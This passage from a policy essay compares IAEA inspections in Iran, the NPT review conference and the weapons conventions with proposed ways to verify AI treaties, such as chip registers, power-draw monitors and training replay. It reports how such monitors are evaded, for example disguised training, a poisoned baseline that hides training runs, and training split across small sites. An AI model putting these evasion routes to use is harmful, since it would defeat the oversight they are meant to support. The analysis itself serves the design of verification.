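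DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on the day of the vote, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day.

### When declared sites are bombed

The United States struck three facilities on 22 June, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how inspection broke down. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted another critical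 resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, after a memorandum between Washington and Tehran, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. By late November, inspectors still had not entered the bombed sites.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. But they left inspectors unable to account for the enriched uranium Iran already had. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 this included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, close to weapons grade. About 42 kg of uranium at that level contains the agency's "significant quantity" for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

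Suppose inspectors return and Iran shows them 390 kg of uranium and says the other 51 kg is under a collapsed tunnel. The missing amount would be more than one bomb's worth. Before the war, inspectors could have checked this claim against seals, cameras and recent measurements. Now their last figures date from June 2025, so a new check is long overdue by the IAEA's one-month standard. Inspectors might have to dig out and measure contaminated rubble, and some of the uranium could be impossible to recover. Iran would have trouble proving its claim even if it were true, and could use the collapse as an excuse if it had hidden the uranium.

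Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspectors on site. In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked for access because the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran replied that the site had been attacked.

Bombing also affects what states will be willing to declare. A safeguards declaration identifies sites that an enemy might attack, and Iran now argues that anything it tells inspectors could help its enemies. Israel and the United States have extensive intelligence of their own, and no public evidence shows that they relied on information from inspectors. But a government deciding whether to declare a new plant would have to consider that its declaration could help an attacker. After Israel bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, Iraq's secret enrichment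 work grew greatly over the following years.

Iran also argued to the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", which resembles a plea of force majeure. This is plausible for a tunnel full of rubble, but much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA says the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and for written reports that officials could prepare in an office. The law on countermeasures would not help Iran much either, because Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, which did not attack it. Iran has a stronger complaint against the attackers, because the IAEA's General Conference has declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

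### The standoff in November 2026

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that this was the first such report in 20 years and that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. Both voted against the resolution.

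In November the IAEA said it needed access urgently and could send inspectors at short notice. It also said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant contained nuclear material. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

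The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented access, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran answered that it could not resume normal inspections while the United States and Israel threatened new attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran's objection that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found. Iran also complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim.

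Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions permit, but its officials have set demanding conditions. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. The IAEA could probably condemn the attacks more easily than it could guarantee that no one would bomb Iran again.

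Inspectors detected Iran's breaches, though late and with help from outsiders, and the breaches led to years of sanctions and then a war. Yet by late 2026 the IAEA knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before the bombing.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The dispute over Iran also prevented the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from agreeing on a document at their review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences had failed in the same way. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

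The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence in the draft text saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

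Agreement might have failed even without Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to disputes over Ukraine and North Korea. The drafters had dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, so the final draft did not mention the only state to have left the treaty and built a bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also cut.

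The treaty remains in force, and an agreed document would not have given inspectors any new powers. The more serious problem is whether the treaty's five nuclear powers are keeping their own promise to negotiate disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be keeping the promise. But no agency is responsible for judging whether he is right, which gives states without nuclear weapons less reason to accept closer inspection.

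### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. After helping to draft the convention, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the convention gave it no right to send investigators. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

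Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and outsiders never saw Russia's main military laboratories. States negotiated for years over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose commercial and defence secrets.

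Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. Governments had chosen to declare these weapons, so their destruction does not prove that inspectors can find hidden ones. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, its strongest tool.

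Syria was a much harder test of the system. It joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy by 2014. But the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017.

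The finding had little effect. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The government of Bashar al-Assad never fully accounted for its weapons. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back.

The comparison between the two conventions is imperfect, because it is easier to disguise a biological weapons laboratory as a medical one than a nerve gas factory as a pesticide plant. Inspection still made a clear difference to what other states knew. The Soviet Union could dismiss the Sverdlovsk accusations for 13 years, while an independent body named the Syrian air force within about three years of the 2017 attacks. Inspection also helped eliminate most of Syria's declared stockpile during a civil war, but it could not make Assad's government comply fully while a permanent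 member of the Security Council protected it.

### Only nine nuclear-armed states

Despite these failures, defenders of the nuclear treaty can point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea. Of the more than 180 states that joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, only North Korea has gone on to build and test a bomb.

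The number alone cannot show how much of this the treaty caused. Most members had neither the means nor the desire to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. Some that were interested had other reasons to stop. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons projects under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection, and South Africa decided it no longer needed its arsenal. Kennedy may also have been too pessimistic.

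The treaty's success rate should therefore count only the members that would have tried to build a bomb without it. If there were only ten, the rate should be out of ten, and it would be misleading to say that the treaty has worked more than 99% of the time. Counting the members that were caught trying would not identify those ten, because it leaves out any government that never started because it feared detection. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that membership made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after they tried to correct for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. Their result suggests that the treaty did have some effect, but it does not show how much of that effect came from inspectors and how much from the promise itself.

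## Whether inspectors could check AI development

Nuclear inspectors can measure nuclear material, and an AI treaty would need an equivalent that every dangerous project requires and that outsiders can find and measure. Algorithms and training data are poor candidates because people can copy them and carry them across borders undetected. Most proposals therefore choose advanced chips and the number of operations they perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and operations are a measurable proxy for what a model can do.

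### Chips and uranium compared

Many countries mine uranium, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new advanced chip.

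Inspectors can detect past uranium enrichment more easily than past AI training. A swab from a wall can show that someone enriched uranium there years ago, but a chip used in a banned training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions once its owner clears the memory. Large groups of chips are still conspicuous because they use as much electricity as a town and need cooling equipment.

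Civilian use is a bigger problem for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. Fuel for power stations usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and a bomb about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. But chips that run a hospital's software can train a forbidden model later the same day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

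A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which, unlike plutonium, can be copied by anyone who has them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Training resembles enrichment, and the finished weights resemble a bomb that its owner can copy at almost no cost. Most proposals therefore concentrate on training.

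### How long a training run takes

The time a training run takes is its total operations divided by the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each chip performs per second. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but might reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, in real training.

California's SB 53 applies to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second. With a tenth of the chips, it takes ten times as long. The table also gives the times for 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

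| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days |

To hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a government would have to conceal a very large site for a month or a fairly large one for most of a year. In that time, employees could talk and neighbours could notice the construction. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is much harder to enforce because a secret site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

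### Shavit's plan and the studies of 2025

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early detailed plan for checking such limits. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep records of every training run, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and match each snapshot to a declared run.

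Inspectors could reduce the work by checking only a sample of chips. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips took part in a secret run. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, the chance that they would miss all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. But Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems and noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

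Two large studies followed in July 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the task in two. Inspectors must check that developers used their declared computing as they claimed, and that there was no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The study describes six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
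- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues thought the three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, and expected that states could evade the other three until researchers had made substantial progress.

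Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) considered several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust, according to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the work. Other researchers have since begun to test individual checks.

### Finding the chips

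A register would give each advanced chip an identity and record where it went after leaving the factory. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware checks by readiness, considers a register feasible in the near term because it requires engineering but no fundamental research. Existing chips would be harder to register than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would stay untraced. One per cent of those would be enough to fill the 10,000-chip site in the table. A register of owners would also not show who was using the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the ones they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

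Ansari describes a way to check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years.

Inspectors could visit registered sites to count the chips and confirm that particular machines were switched off. Ansari considers such visits possible today. But an inspector cannot tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it, and visits take too much labour to be continuous.

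Unregistered sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In their test, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But for their estimate they assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries seriously to conceal them.

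### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Many recent experiments measure the electricity that chips draw. A model in training repeatedly processes examples and then adjusts its weights, and the adjustment changes the current. A model that is only answering questions does not adjust its weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and other work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, testing each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training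 under three disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

This method is weak because inspectors have to anticipate how a cheat will disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by recording a chip doing permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. In tests on one H200 chip, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained prohibited training. But it depends on baseline recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level, one kind of hidden training went completely undetected, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

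False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run would set off thousands at once, but an experiment on a single chip cannot show how well that would work.

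A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be much simpler to install. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so their total power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Only one of eight hiding strategies defeated it in short observations, and over a full day it caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way. In small-scale training, that strategy required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

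These figures come from simulated power data, however, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector. A trial in a real data centre would be a much better test. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead calculates the most hidden computation that a given record of power use allows. That figure may be more useful for a treaty with a numerical limit.

### Repeating part of the work

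Inspectors could test a developer's records by repeating parts of the training run. The developer would save intermediate versions of the model during training and give inspectors a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would choose a few stretches of the run, repeat the training on the declared data from the saved version at the start of each stretch, and compare the result with the next saved version. Repeating 1% of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 1,000 chips 29 days.

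Two machines may round numbers slightly differently, so an honest developer's results might not match exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts small differences and repeats blocks of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, inside a protected part of a processor. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports a working system that produces signed training records, but only for simpler models that classify or make predictions from tables and images. Both are far from handling a frontier training run, and Ansari thinks proof of training still needs research. Even if it worked perfectly, it would confirm only the runs that a developer declared.

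### Devices on chips and cables

A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would measure the chip's operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, a treaty could not rely on them until some time between 2032 and 2034.

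Engineers could fit network devices to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues, building partly on an idea from Harack and colleagues, have designed a gateway through which all data would enter and leave. The gateway would compute hashes of the traffic and send only these to the inspectors, who could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to make sure nothing else leaks out.

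Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out over the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. The building would also need guards, because an employee could otherwise leave with the weights on a drive.

### People who would know

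Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Barnett argues that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so other countries might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The record from arms control is mixed. Exiles exposed Iran's plant at Natanz, but the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden until a scientist defected. AI companies may also need fewer people for a secret project as AI systems do more of the research.

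### What a count of operations misses

Even an accurate count would become less useful as training became more efficient. The computing needed for a given capability may fall much faster than the threefold annual reduction that Scher and colleagues cite. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, gives an estimate at the high end.

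If the computation needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and 1,000 chips could then train it in 29 days at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. If it falls only twofold a year, the same chips would need about two years to train the model. Epoch AI's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including data that other models generate. If so, progress might slow once a treaty stopped anyone from training larger models. Still, a limit fixed for five years would probably be obsolete well before the end. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, thinks governments would have to restrict some research too, but inspectors could not tell from a register of chips what ideas researchers are working on.

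Developers can also improve a model after its main training, by fine-tuning it or letting it work longer on each problem, without necessarily exceeding a limit on training. Ansari mentions another loophole, transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one.

Developers could also get around a limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. Rahman simulated this and found that a developer could exceed both existing and proposed thresholds, though costs would rise steeply for the largest runs. Rahman suggests remedies such as registering smaller groups of chips and tracking chip sales more closely.

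A training limit does not restrict models that already exist, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once its weights exist, a government cannot prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Shavit thought that using hardware to enforce rules on small-scale uses of AI would require unacceptable surveillance of people's own computers.

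### Trade secrets and military sites

Inspection would give outsiders, perhaps from a rival power, access to some of the most valuable software in the world. The usual answer is to show inspectors hashes instead of the data, and to repeat calculations in a facility that both sides guard. Power sensors could also expose secrets, though they seem less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to reconstruct a model's structure and weights. A treaty would therefore have to limit how finely the sensors measured and what inspectors could do with the recordings. A meter for the whole building would carry less risk because it records much less detail.

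Military data centres are harder to inspect. Barnett expects that some governments will refuse to admit inspectors, and then even a government with nothing to hide could not prove it. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm this. This would be convincing for the chips inspectors could see, but no army would willingly switch off computers it was using.

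A register of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets, a complaint Iran makes about its nuclear declarations. Some proposals would add a remote off-switch to each chip, but Ansari thinks many states would reject a switch that gave another government power over their computers. Baker and colleagues recommend that any such measure require the approval of several parties. Governments might accept these risks in return for assurance about a rival. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to widen cooperation between the two countries.

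### Which promises inspectors could check

With present methods, states could check compliance with a promise to declare large data centres, admit inspectors and keep particular chips switched off. They would also have a good chance of finding an undeclared site with 100,000 chips. Within a few years, they could probably track new chips from the factory, if the countries that make them cooperated.

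Checking a promise to use a declared data centre only for running existing models needs more engineering. Power meters are the most promising method because they would work with existing chips and early results are good, but researchers must first test them in real data centres whose operators are trying to cheat. A promise to keep each training run below a set number of operations would take longer to verify, because inspectors would need secure counters or would have to repeat parts of very large runs.

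Inspectors have no known way to verify that a country is not hiding a small group of chips, that it has destroyed every copy of a model, or that its researchers have not found a more efficient way to train. They also could not confirm that a model below the limit is safe, because the number of operations used to train it is only a rough guide to what it can do.

A treaty could make some of these gaps less serious by treating obstruction itself as a breach, an option Baker and colleagues mention. If a government turned inspectors away or destroyed its training records, other states could then hold it responsible without proving what it had trained.
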